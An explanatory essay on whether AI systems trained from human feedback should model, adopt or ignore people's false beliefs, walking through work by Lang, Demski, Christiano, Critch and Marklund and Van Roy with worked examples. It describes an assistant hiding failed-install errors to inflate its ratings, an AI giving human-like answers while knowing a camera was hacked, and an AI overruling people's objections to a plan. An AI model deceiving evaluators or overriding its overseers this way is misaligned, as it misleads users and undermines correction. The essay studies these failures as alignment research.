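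It is less clear that the algorithm found what people believed. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react in time would also play as if the game were slower, and would also benefit from a slower craft. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may also know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much mental effort. The study compared their assistance only with no assistance, so it can't show whether simply slowing the craft down would have worked as well. This hardly matters for landing the craft, but an AI that inferred what people know could be wrong.

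The method also has practical limits. It assumes that a person's beliefs stay fixed while the AI is learning them. For the continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues described those beliefs with at most seven numbers. Above all, the method needs tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues say it could in principle work without known goals, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

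### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, developers rarely know the evaluators' goals in advance, because the training is supposed to discover them. But developers do know what they showed the evaluators, and can infer a lot from this about what the evaluators believed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of what the AI did.

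The main example is an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers and can hide error messages from the user. When no error appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to her and an untouched system is worth 0. If she sees an error, she scores the attempt −5. If she sees nothing and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she scores it −0.5. Hiding the error therefore raises the assistant's score by 4.5 points, although the computer is in the same condition.

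As with the hacked restaurant booking, standard RLHF credits her score to what really happened. Let the return $G$ be the total reward over a sequence of events. When each sequence $\vec{s}$ produces a definite observation $\vec{o}$, training therefore learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}')$$

where $B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to $\vec{s}'$ after seeing $\vec{o}$. This is a measure of how good the events look. Lang and colleagues prove that if an AI trained to maximise it falls short of the best real performance, it must do at least one of two things. Deceptive inflation means making its performance look better than it is, as the driver assistant does. Overjustification means paying a real cost to make a good impression, for example by cluttering the output with long logs so that the user can see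 it has been working.

The evaluator could avoid the problem if she knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. For example, if she knew that it hid every failure, seeing no errors would no longer reassure her. Her estimate of how good its behaviour was would then be right on average, even if she observed nothing. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* provides some direct evidence that people's beliefs affect their feedback. Its study found that giving people different impressions of an agent's abilities changed their preferences between the agent's actions by a statistically significant amount. The paper also gives an example in which an evaluator wrongly expects the agent to behave perfectly after training, so she prefers a path that makes the trained agent worse. These beliefs are about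 what an agent can do, whereas the user in the driver example is wrong about what the assistant has already done.

### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

In an early RLHF experiment, which OpenAI described in 2017, evaluators praised a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré propose that an AI treat such praise as praise for the grasp the evaluators thought they saw. To do that, the AI needs to know how sure they were that the hand had grasped the ball.

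The calculation uses a belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$ from earlier work by Lang and colleagues. Each row is an observation the evaluator might make, each column is an event that might have happened, and each entry is the probability she gives that event after making that observation. If $G$ lists how much she values each event, her scores are $G_{\mathcal{O}} = \mathbf{B}\,G$. The AI has her scores and $\mathbf{B}$, and must solve for $G$.

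Suppose there are two possible outcomes, a grasp and a hover, and she watches two clips. After the first she is 80% sure that she saw a grasp, and after the second she is 50% sure. She scores them 8 and 5:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} G_{\text{grasp}} \\ G_{\text{hover}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only solution is a reward of 10 for a grasp and 0 for a hover. The hand may have hovered in both clips. If so, standard RLHF would have assigned hovering a reward of 8 in one clip and 5 in the other. With the belief matrix, the AI learns that grasping is good and hovering is worthless, even though the evaluator never saw a grasp or recognised a hover.

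If she had watched only the first clip, many answers would fit her score of 8. Grasping could be worth 10 and hovering 0, both could be worth 8, or grasping could be worth 6 and hovering 16. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. Any two of these answers differ by a multiple of $(1, -4)$, which leaves her expected value for the clip unchanged. Asking her to score the same clip again wouldn't help, but with two outcomes, a second clip that gave her different beliefs would remove the ambiguity. With more outcomes, the AI generally needs more kinds of evidence, varied enough that the rows of $\mathbf{B}$ together determine the value of every outcome.

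The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the belief matrix. If the first clip had left her only 40% sure of a grasp, she would have scored it 4. An AI that still assumed 80% would calculate that a grasp is worth 3.3 and a hover 6.7, and would train the hand to hover. Lang and colleagues prove a robustness result that offers some reassurance about errors in the assumed beliefs, and in their small proof-of-concept experiments, modelling what the evaluator could see improved performance. But they warn that in some realistic cases, even when the AI has the evaluator's beliefs exactly right, the remaining ambiguity is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results.

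Most evaluators in RLHF just compare two clips, which reveals only the difference between the clips' scores. The AI can't tell from this whether every score should be 10 points higher, but that doesn't matter for choosing between actions. For simplicity, the main theory in Lang and Forré assumes that the evaluator gives exact scores.

### Features she notices and features she misses

Nobody watching a long recording assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore replace sequences with features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security hole. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the list of features that a sequence of events $\xi$ really has, $\epsilon(o)$ the features that the evaluator believes are present when she sees $o$, and $R$ how much she values each feature. The real value of the events and her score for them are then

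$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle$$

where the brackets mean multiplying each feature by its value and adding up the results.

In one example, an evaluator reviews blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. If she doesn't notice a hole in any other block, her scores contain no information about how she feels about security holes, and a reward function that rewards the AI for adding them fits her feedback as well as the true one does. But suppose she gives the block with the hidden hole 3 points, and an otherwise identical block with an obvious hole −4. The AI can then infer that a hole she notices lowers her score by 7 points. If the AI can see the hole she missed, it can correct her score for the first block from 3 to −4.

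So the evaluator can miss some problems, but she has to notice each kind at least sometimes, because the method can't detect a flaw that no evaluator ever recognises.

Prior knowledge can sometimes make up for missing feedback. Lang and Forré give the example of a small grid containing a hand and a button. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so a layout and its upside-down mirror image look the same to her. An AI that allows for any reward function can't rule out that she likes pressing the button in one layout and dislikes it equally in the other. If it assumes that she doesn't care which way up the scene is, this ambiguity disappears.

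### When nobody can write down the evaluator's beliefs

So far we have assumed that the AI knows which features the evaluator cares about and when she thinks they are present. No developer has this information about a real person. Lang and Forré relax the requirement with an idea they call belief model covering. A belief model consists of a set of features, a rule for when they are really present, a rule for when the evaluator believes they are, and a range of possible ways to value them. One belief model covers another if, for every way of valuing the second model's features, there is a way of valuing the first model's features that gives the same real values and the same scores.

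Suppose an evaluator judges code partly by a vague sense of how safe it is, while an AI tracks ten specific kinds of security hole. If her sense of safety is a weighted sum of the ten, and the AI is right about when she notices each of them, its model covers hers. Lang and Forré prove that if the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any values that reproduce her scores will also give the correct real values. The AI therefore doesn't have to find out what she means by "safe". The drawback is that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and it takes more varied feedback to determine the values of ten features than of one.

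They suggest getting the features from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. As such a model processes text or video, it produces long lists of internal numbers. Other research has found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers, which is the kind of relationship that covering needs. The proposal then has four steps:

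1. Give the foundation model what the evaluator saw and record its internal numbers.
2. Find the set of weights on those numbers that best predicts her scores.
3. Give the model the full record of what happened and apply the same weights to its new internal numbers.
4. Train the AI on the resulting estimates of real value.

The first step goes wrong if the foundation model infers more from the evidence than she does. It might detect the security hole that she missed, and the second step would then treat the hole as a reason she approved. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to avoid this. Researchers could begin with cases where the evaluator only lacks information, so that a smarter observer would see no more in the same evidence. They could prompt the model to interpret the evidence as a typical human evaluator would. Or they could use a version of the model from partway through its training,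 in the hope that it misses the same things people do.

A known weakness of the prompting idea is that a prompt may change a model's output without changing its internal numbers in the same way. Researchers could sometimes tell from those numbers that a statement was true even while the model output that it was false. More encouragingly, Lang and Forré also mention a model trained to predict human behaviour whose internal numbers could predict people's brain activity. They describe matching the evaluator's understanding as the most speculative part of the proposal.

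When the evaluator is just missing information, the proposal differs from ordinary RLHF only in training the reward model on what the evaluator saw instead of the full record. In the driver example, the reward model would learn from the cases where the error was visible that the evaluator dislikes failed installations. If it were later given the full record, it might mark down the hidden failures too.

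Lang and Forré ran no experiments to test these ideas. They proved the results on ambiguity and covering, but the foundation-model proposal is an untested sketch that they call preliminary. They recommend first trying it on artificial evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers have chosen, so that the researchers can check the results against the right answer.

More recent theory supports the warning about inaccurate beliefs, but approaches the problem from the AI's side. Zolnouri and Cayci argue that when someone talks to a language model, the hidden state includes the person's beliefs, goals and interpretations, which the system can only estimate. Their error bound has a part that more comparisons won't remove. They also show that a reward model which looks only at the latest observation can't distinguish histories that end with the same observation, while one that correctly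 tracks the hidden state can.

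## The case for planning with the person's own beliefs

In *Policy Alignment*, Demski argues that an AI that has worked out what the woman believes about the shops should not discard her mistakes and keep only her goals. He thinks an AI that pursues her goals using its own beliefs can do things she would strongly object to, even if it knows her goals perfectly. He wrote the post after Stuart Armstrong, who studies the difficulty of inferring human values, challenged him to give examples.

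### The formula

Demski assumes that the person is perfectly rational, which sets aside slips and temptation. She has probabilities $P_H$ and a utility function $U_H$, which is like a reward function except that it scores whole possible worlds. The AI is in some state of information $e$, which covers everything it has seen and worked out, and $R(e)$ is the action it takes in that state. A policy-aligned AI chooses

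$$R(e) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s \in S} P_H\big(s \mid R(e) = a\big)\, U_H(s)$$

For each action $a$ it could take in state $e$, the AI considers every way the world might be, multiplies how good she would find it by how likely she would think it if the AI took that action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Belief modelling differs only in replacing her probabilities, $P_H$, with the AI's own, $P_R$.

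One advantage is that the AI doesn't have to separate the person's beliefs from her goals. Her choices may not be enough to separate them, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce exactly the same choices.

### Why her mistakes need not last

A policy-aligned AI won't keep sending noodle orders to the curry shop if she trusts its information more than her own. The formula allows for this because $e$ includes the AI's listing of the shops.

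Suppose she is 90% sure that the corner shop sells noodles, and thinks the AI's listing is right 95% of the time. The listing shows curry. By her own probabilities, there was a 4.5% chance that the shop sells noodles and the listing wrongly shows curry, and a 9.5% chance that the shop sells curry and the listing correctly shows it. In all other cases the listing shows noodles, so they don't affect what the AI should do when the listing shows curry. The chance that the shop sells curry is therefore 9.5 out of 14, or about 68%.

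Suppose noodles from the corner shop are worth 2 to her and a failed order is worth 0. Noodles from the noodle bar, which she would accept exists, are worth 1.5 because of a delivery charge. An order to the corner shop has an expected value of 0.64, so the AI orders from the noodle bar. If she thinks the listing is right only 70% of the time, the corner shop's expected value rises to 1.59 and the AI orders from there. She then gets no dinner because she doesn't trust the listing enough, and her original mistake about the shop would not have caused this on its own.

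Demski compares this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps its starting probabilities and uses them to choose the best response to each possible observation. The agent still usually behaves as if it had learned, because it plans different responses to different evidence.

The AI can also use methods the person couldn't carry out. If she trusts some algorithm's predictions more than her own, or would trust them under conditions the AI can check, her own beliefs imply that the AI should use it. Demski gives the example of someone who trusts a planning program and can describe problems at work precisely enough for it to solve. The AI would run the program and tell her the answers. If she expected the program to find plans that met the description but caused trouble elsewhere, the AI wouldn't use it. Demski admits that people can easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

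A commenter doubted that the AI would tell her the answer. She might approve of "tell me the best schedule" but think that any particular schedule was unlikely to be the best. If the AI judges the particular schedule by her beliefs, it won't tell her. Demski thought he could prove otherwise and promised to try. One reply is that she should judge the schedule knowing that the trusted program produced it, but that requires her to have beliefs about what the program's output would mean.

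### When the AI and the person disagree

In Demski's most practical example, the AI expects a plan to go well and people expect it to go badly. The AI and the people have very different starting beliefs, and the AI must decide immediately, with no time for a test.

Suppose a plan's success is worth 10 to people, its failure −10, and doing nothing 0. The AI thinks the plan has a 95% chance of success, so by its beliefs the plan is worth 9. People give it a 10% chance, even after taking the AI's confidence into account, so by their beliefs it is worth −8. An AI that uses belief modelling goes ahead with the plan, while a policy-aligned AI does nothing.

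Demski thinks the AI should hold back when people expect the plan to fail. If the AI really is right 95% of the time in such cases, holding back leaves them much worse off. But they also think the AI's confidence is misplaced, so they have no reason to want an AI that overrules them.

He considers the reply that an AI using belief modelling would avoid this position because people value being involved in big decisions about their future. The reply works only if they value involvement enough. If being overruled counts as a loss of 5 by their own values, the AI still calculates that the plan is worth 4 and goes ahead with it.

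A policy-aligned AI also needs its own beliefs, because it has to estimate what people believe and want. Demski thinks this is less worrying, since the AI uses its own beliefs only for that estimate. To go wrong in this example, it would have to miss that people hate the plan, which is probably easier to find out than whether the plan will work.

His other examples come from decision theory. In counterfactual mugging, a being called Omega, which reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100. Under updateless decision theory, you should pay anyway.

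Demski replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the AI has in memory and the person doesn't know. To her the digit is as random as a coin toss, so she wants the AI to pay. The AI has known the digit from the start and never saw any chance of winning, so it refuses, and it might even try to stop her from playing. A commenter thought the AI was right to protect her from a certain loss, and Demski accepted that the example won't persuade anyone who thinks you shouldn't pay. The example is also hard to accept because the AI's belief about the digit is better than hers.

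An AI could also start out knowing too little. Demski imagines one that begins with the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every world a computer could simulate, and more to simpler worlds. It might consider some alien world more probable than ours, and agree to serve alien values here in return for the aliens serving human values there. An AI planning with people's own probabilities would accept this bargain only if those people would. Demski doesn't think this exact bargain is very likely, but he finds it plausible that such a broad prior would produce some similarly strange result.

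### Should the AI buy the lottery ticket?

The commenter who questioned the pi example offered a simpler case. An AI has worked out the winning lottery number using a simulation too complex to explain in time. Its owner doesn't know this and would disapprove of buying a ticket. The commenter thinks the AI should buy it anyway. She would prefer that it explain first, but if it can't, she would still rather be rich.

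Demski replied that the answer depends on whether she thinks the AI is well calibrated about lottery tickets, meaning that things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. If she thinks it is, she will like the policy of buying tickets when the AI is confident, and a policy-aligned AI will buy this one. If she thinks it is badly calibrated, she has no reason to want the ticket. He added that it makes no sense for people to build an AI that acts in ways they have good reason to consider unreliable.

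She doesn't need to trust the AI much to buy a cheap ticket. Suppose the ticket costs $2, the prize is $10 million and a random number has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning. Judged on the money alone, the ticket is worth buying if its chance is better than 1 in 5 million, so she only has to think the AI's number is about three times as likely to win as a random one. The dispute matters more when the AI proposes risking a lot. If it proposed spending $10,000 of her savings on the same prize, she would need to put its chance of being right above 1 in 1,000.

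In the remaining case, the AI does know the number and she wrongly distrusts it. The commenter said that an AI with the true utility function and perfectly accurate beliefs would be good enough, even if it couldn't justify itself to anyone, but conceded that nobody seems able to build one. Demski answered that accurate beliefs alone give people no reason to trust an AI, and that people might reasonably decide it is overconfident and want to shut it down. The commenter was judging the AI by its results and Demski by whether people have good grounds to trust it beforehand, but they largely agreed about what to aim for in practice.

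They didn't settle how a policy-aligned AI would outperform the person it helps. The commenter pointed out that an AI's usual advantage is better estimates of what will happen, which policy alignment appears to give up. The AI could explain its plan until the person approved, but then it would be aligned with beliefs that it can manipulate. Another commenter objected that the whole point of a smarter AI is to achieve things its owner can't foresee, in ways she wouldn't think of. A third suggested using the AI's beliefs for now, but having it ask whenever its choice differed too much from what people would approve. That would help with most purchases that would surprise the owner, but not with a ticket the AI must buy before it can explain.

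### Which beliefs should the AI adopt?

Real people don't have a single consistent set of probabilities. Someone may think a plan is safe when it's described one way and dangerous when it's described another. Demski acknowledges that the AI would have to work out which of her beliefs are errors and which are really hers. An AI that models her beliefs has to do the same with her goals.

Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment" in the comments, thought the choice depended on what probabilities are. If they are something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they measure how much a person cares about each possible world, he thought the AI should perhaps learn that person's probabilities and use them.

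Demski replied that someone who is confused about probability would change her beliefs a lot if she heard good philosophical arguments. An AI planning with her beliefs would take that into account and might work hard to find such arguments. But he said he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely". In *Alternate Alignment Ideas*, Demski (2019) later grouped the post with others he called brainstorming.

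He returned to the subject when discussing what John Wentworth calls the pointers problem. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, and not just about what they can see. An AI's model may be very different, so the AI has to find what in its own model corresponds to those things, and sometimes nothing does. If a woman wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace and the AI's model contains no ghosts, the AI can't just combine her goals with its own beliefs.

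Demski argued that how to handle such cases depends on the person's own preferences, so researchers shouldn't impose a general answer. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the AI may make plans she doesn't trust, even if it knows her goals well. If she does trust the AI's model of the world, an AI that starts from her beliefs will trust that model too. He concluded that learning a person's prior, the beliefs she brings to new evidence, is as much a part of alignment as learning her values.

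Demski used "her prior" to mean the one she would endorse on reflection, which may differ from anything researchers could extract from her behaviour or her brain. People have always had to revise their picture of the world when something they valued turned out not to exist, and the AI would learn how they think such revisions should go. Using this prior avoids many crude mistakes, but it is harder to learn because nobody acts consistently on the beliefs she would endorse after reflection. Demski's claim that using her prior loses nothing is true only if her trust in the AI is about right. For example, the woman who wrongly thinks the listing is right 70% of the time goes without dinner.

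A commenter replying in the same discussion agreed that the best solution needed the wider philosophical work, but was more hopeful about a general method for matching the AI's model to a person's. In cases like the ghost, where no match exists, the method would report an error instead of supplying a wrong match.

#### Two people who believe different things

Policy alignment came out of a conversation between Demski and Andrew Critch, who has studied what happens when people with different beliefs share one AI. He and his colleagues looked for Pareto-optimal behaviour, meaning behaviour that can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs. They proved that an AI behaving this way must increasingly favour the goals of whoever's beliefs turn out to be more accurate. Critch discussed this work with Filan on the podcast AXRP.

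Suppose two flatmates share an AI and their goals start with equal weight. One is 80% sure that the corner shop sells curry, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. If they learn that it sells curry, the first flatmate's goals count four times as much as the second's. In effect, they bet their influence over the AI on whether the shop sells curry, and both could happily agree to this beforehand because each expected to be right.

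Critch thinks the arrangement could lead to many bad outcomes, and he doesn't recommend it. He studied it because people are more likely to cooperate if they can find a plan that each of them prefers to acting alone. Even so, an AI that respects everyone's beliefs at the start may end up serving mainly the person whose beliefs were right.

### Choosing what the person would approve of

In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano proposes an AI called Arthur that serves a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Demski thought this was similar to his own idea, but not similar enough for both to be called "approval", so he dropped his original name, policy approval. Demski's formula uses the person's probabilities and utilities to calculate what she would want,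 while Arthur only has to predict a rating.

If Hugh had a few hours to rate an order to the corner shop, he would probably look up the menu. Arthur can therefore avoid a mistake that Hugh would make in a hurry, without Hugh spending any time on it. Christiano is wary of imagining much longer deliberation, because Hugh might end up with different priorities or decide he was living in a simulation.

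The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how good his decisions can be. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not win. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead rate Arthur's smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to examine next. An AI that made billions of small decisions, each as Hugh would make it after careful thought, could be much smarter than Hugh.

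How Hugh gives his ratings also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across, and assumes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so he crosses. He would also cross if the chance of collapse were 49%.

Christiano recommends that Hugh rate actions by what Arthur could have known, and penalize disasters much more than needless caution. Suppose Hugh gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for staying off a safe one. Crossing now has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur does not cross.

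Christiano expects this approach to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and barely looks at the options, Arthur will act halfheartedly, but he won't aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's goals. A more serious problem is that Arthur might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. Christiano suggests that Arthur also use Hugh's approval to make internal decisions, including which calculations to run. He thinks the most important open question is probably whether this is realistic.

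### Answering as the person would

In later work, Christiano warns that an AI trained to answer people's questions might learn to give the answers they would give themselves, even when it knows better. He imagines an AI that watches a video and answers questions about what is happening. Its own model of the world may be far more detailed than a person's, so an honest answer requires translation. Writing $o$ for the video and $q$ for the question, the two ways of answering are

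$$\text{honest} = A\big(q,\; c(P_R(\cdot \mid o))\big), \qquad \text{human-like} = A\big(q,\; P_H(\cdot \mid o)\big)$$

The honest method uses the AI's model to work out what is probably happening, translates this into human terms with $c$, and applies $A$ to get the answer. The human-like method works out what a person would conclude from the same video and answers accordingly.

If the video is accurate, both methods can give the correct answer, that there is a cat in the room. But suppose someone has hacked the camera to show a cat, and the AI can tell. The honest answer is that the video is fake, while the human-like answer is that there is a cat. If training uses only cases where people can judge the truth from the video, it won't reveal which method the AI has learned. Christiano worries that training may favour the human-like method because it is simpler. A person's model of the world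 might be fairly easy to describe, whereas $c$ could be very complicated. He isn't confident of this, and says he doesn't think human cognition really works the way his simplified example assumes.

Christiano considers several remedies. One uses the fact that a small change to the hack might produce a visible glitch, which would make the human-like interpretation jump from "there is a cat" to "someone has hacked the camera", though the situation had barely changed. Developers could perhaps train the AI to avoid such jumps, but he hasn't found a way to make this work. Another remedy is to have AI assistants collect so much extra evidence that imitating a person's conclusions becomes harder than translating, but that might just lead to a contest between people building better sensors and people learning to fool them.

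A policy-aligned AI could in principle avoid being fooled by the hacked camera. Demski's formula uses what the person would think given the AI's full state of information $e$, which includes its evidence of the hack, while the human-like method uses only what she would think after watching the video. Developers who trained an AI on people's reactions to what they saw could easily get the human-like method when they wanted Demski's. And if the evidence is in a form that people can't understand, it is unclear what they would think given $e$. Demski recognises that $e$ may be a huge stream of data that no human could fully follow. He suggests that the AI choose between compact descriptions of how it will behave, but says this isn't entirely satisfactory, since even a short program can be too hard for people to understand.

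## Which assumption leads to the largest errors?

Belief adoption and assuming correctness do equally badly if the AI orders the woman a single dinner on her own street. An AI that adopts her beliefs orders noodles from the corner shop, and gets curry if the shop no longer cooks anything else. An AI that assumes she is right orders the curry on purpose, so she gets the same wrong dinner either way. The two approaches give different results when the AI applies what it learned from her walk to meals in other places.

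### Ten more meals

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The AI has seen the woman walk to the corner shop once. It now orders her next ten meals without any feedback from her. One meal is on the street with the corner shop, and the other nine are in parts of town where she and the AI agree about what every shop sells. Both dishes are available at every meal. The one she wants is worth +10 to her, and the other −10.

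Suppose she wanted noodles and hadn't heard about the new menu. An AI that uses belief modelling works out that she wants noodles and finds them every time, for a total of 100. An AI that uses belief adoption also works out that she wants noodles, and it gets the nine meals elsewhere right. On her own street, it relies on her idea of the corner shop and gets her a curry, so its total is 80. An AI that assumes she is right concludes that she likes curry, orders it ten times and scores −100.

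An AI that shares a person's false belief goes wrong only where that belief affects what the AI does. If the AI instead assumes the person is right about the world, the false belief leads it to infer the wrong goal, which it then pursues everywhere.

The size of the gap depends on how often her mistake matters. If it matters at $k$ meals out of $N$, belief modelling scores $10N$, belief adoption scores $10(N-2k)$ and assuming correctness scores $-10N$. If the corner shop belonged to a chain that had switched to curry in every branch, she hadn't heard about any of it, and all ten meals were next to a branch, belief adoption would also score −100.

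One mistake can also do more harm than all the others combined. If Bob, the intern in the hospital example, adopts Alice's belief that penicillin is safe for Charlie, Charlie may die, and treating the next nine patients correctly would not make up for that.

No published work seems to compare all three approaches. Critch and Krueger address part of the question in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they warn about models of people that don't allow for false beliefs. When someone fails at a task because of a false belief, an AI with such a model will conclude that the person wanted to fail.

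### When the AI is wrong about her

Now suppose she had heard about the new menu and wanted a curry, but the AI decides she must have expected noodles. With belief modelling, it brings her noodles ten times and scores −100. With belief adoption, it gets the nine meals elsewhere wrong, but on her own street it sends a noodle order to the corner shop and she gets a curry by luck, so it scores −80. Assuming correctness scores 100.

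| What was true | Belief modelling | Belief adoption | Assuming correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted noodles and didn't know the shop had changed | 100 | 80 | −100 |
| She wanted curry and knew the shop had changed | −100 | −80 | 100 |
| She wanted noodles and the shop still sold them | 100 | 100 | −80 |

If only the first two cases are possible and the first has probability $p$, the average scores are $200p-100$ for belief modelling, $160p-80$ for belief adoption, and $100-200p$ for assuming correctness. All three are zero when $p$ is one half, so attributing a false belief to her helps only if the AI is right about it more than half the time.

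The threshold is one half because the stakes are equal. If she wanted a curry because something in the noodles makes her ill, an unwanted bowl of noodles might count as a loss of 30 instead of 10. Belief modelling would then need to be right more than two thirds of the time. An AI that infers beliefs and tastes together, like the model built by Evans and colleagues, can account for this because it keeps a probability for each explanation. In the earlier calculation it gave noodles a probability of about 64%, which is high enough to order them when the stakes are equal but not when they might make her ill.

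In the last row of the table, the AI's listing is wrong and the shop never changed. Belief modelling still does well, even though the AI wrongly thinks she is mistaken. To infer her goal, the AI only needs to know what she expected to find at the shop, and it is right about that. It then gets noodles from the noodle bar. Assuming correctness fails because the AI attributes its own false belief to her and again decides she likes curry.

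She also has no chance to complain in the example. If she objected to the first wrong dish and the AI switched for the other nine, even the worst approach in each of the first two rows would score 80. So the large losses in the table come from a wrong goal that nobody corrects.

### If the AI already knows the goal

A person's false beliefs do much less damage when the AI doesn't have to infer her goal. In the game that Dimitrakakis and colleagues analyse, for example, both players know the reward function. The AI has the correct world model and commits to a plan, and the human responds in the way that looks best according to her own model.

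There are three plans to compare. In the first, the ideal case, the AI and the human both act on the correct model. In the second, the AI knows the human's mistaken model and plans around it. In the third, the AI plans as though the human had the correct model, so it may not predict her response correctly. The second plan provably never does worse than the third, because an AI that knows the human's model could always choose the third plan if it were the best available.

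They also limit how much the third plan can lose compared with the ideal:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma\,\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two world models, and the double bars measure their largest disagreement about the effects of any action. As before, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 10. The AI then loses at most 1.8 if the disagreement is at most 0.01. If the disagreement is 0.1, the formula gives 18, which is more than the 10 the AI could lose, so the guarantee is useful only for small disagreements.

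Still, the possible loss shrinks to zero as the two models become more alike. In the ten-meal example, the woman was wrong about only one shop in town, yet assuming she was right still got the worst possible score. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also ran simulated games, including a driving problem, in which a human could override the AI but incurred a penalty for doing so. They report large gains when the AI knew the human's model. Neither the proof nor the formula covers an AI that plans with the human's beliefs.

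### A grid that doesn't wrap around

In RLHF, a person often compares two short clips of what an AI did. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies what an AI learns from such comparisons when the person is wrong about the world. In its main example, a person wants a robot moving around a grid to reach a treasure quickly. She may wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

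In an illustrative example, a robot starts on the second of six squares in a row, and the treasure is on the sixth. Each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the treasure adds 10. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. Someone who knows there is a wall on the left prefers B, because after A the robot would need five more steps to reach the treasure. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around prefers A, because she expects the robot to reach the treasure with one more step left.

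Marklund and Van Roy consider three ways a person might score a clip. The partial return, which is standard in RLHF, adds up the rewards within the clip. The cumulative advantage adds up how far each move falls short of the best move available. The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the rewards the person expects after the clip.

| Score | Formula | She knows about the wall | She thinks the grid wraps around |
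|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | A: −1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]$ | A: −2, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −2 |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ | A: 4, B: 6 | A: 8, B: 6 |

If she judged the clips by partial return, she would choose A whatever she believed, because it is shorter. That is implausible, since people usually care where a clip is heading. The other two scores change with her beliefs.

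Suppose she chooses by cumulative advantage and thinks the grid wraps around. The AI knows about the wall and assumes that she does too. It learns from her choices that she approves of moving left from the first square. As far as the AI can tell, that move only pushes the robot against the wall, so it concludes that she values pushing against the wall.

#### Why two of the approaches can tie

Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens when an AI acts on a goal that it learned in this way. Let $P$ be the true rules of the environment, $\tilde P$ the rules as the person imagines them and $r$ her real reward function. Given enough comparisons, the AI learns the advantage $\Delta$ of every move as she sees it. It then looks for a reward function $\tilde r$ that would give every move the same advantage under the true rules:

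$$\Delta_{P,\tilde r}(s,a) = \Delta_{\tilde P,r}(s,a)$$

The best move in any state is the one with the highest advantage. The two sides are equal for every move, so the best plan for the wrong goal under the true rules is also the best plan for her real goal under her imagined rules. The AI therefore does what she would think best. An AI that adopts her beliefs behaves the same way, and in the grid both robots end up pushing against the wall.

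Assuming correctness did far worse than belief adoption in the ten meals because the AI had seen her make only one choice. If it had first watched her choose a meal in all ten places, it would have seen her pick noodles nine times and the corner shop once. An AI that allows her tastes to vary from place to place would then conclude that she likes curry on her own street and noodles everywhere else. Its orders would score 80, the same as belief adoption.

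If the AI instead assumes that her tastes are the same everywhere, the nine noodle meals outweigh the one walk to the corner. With $\alpha$ at 1 and a preference of one unit, as in the earlier calculations, the odds that she prefers noodles are about 3,000 to 1. The AI treats the walk as a slip and scores 100, better than belief adoption. So assuming correctness performs worst when the AI learns from choices distorted by a false belief and then applies what it learned where that belief is irrelevant.

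The tie also ends if her beliefs change, for example if she finds out about the wall. Under belief adoption, the robot turns around immediately because its goal was always the treasure. An AI that assumed she was right has inferred that she likes the wall, and it has no reason to revise that until she makes new choices.

### Separating what she wants from what she expects

Marklund and Van Roy recommend that the AI learn from comparisons using the bootstrapped return. The probability that she picks clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is then

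$$p(h,h') = \sigma\big(\text{score}(h)-\text{score}(h')\big)$$

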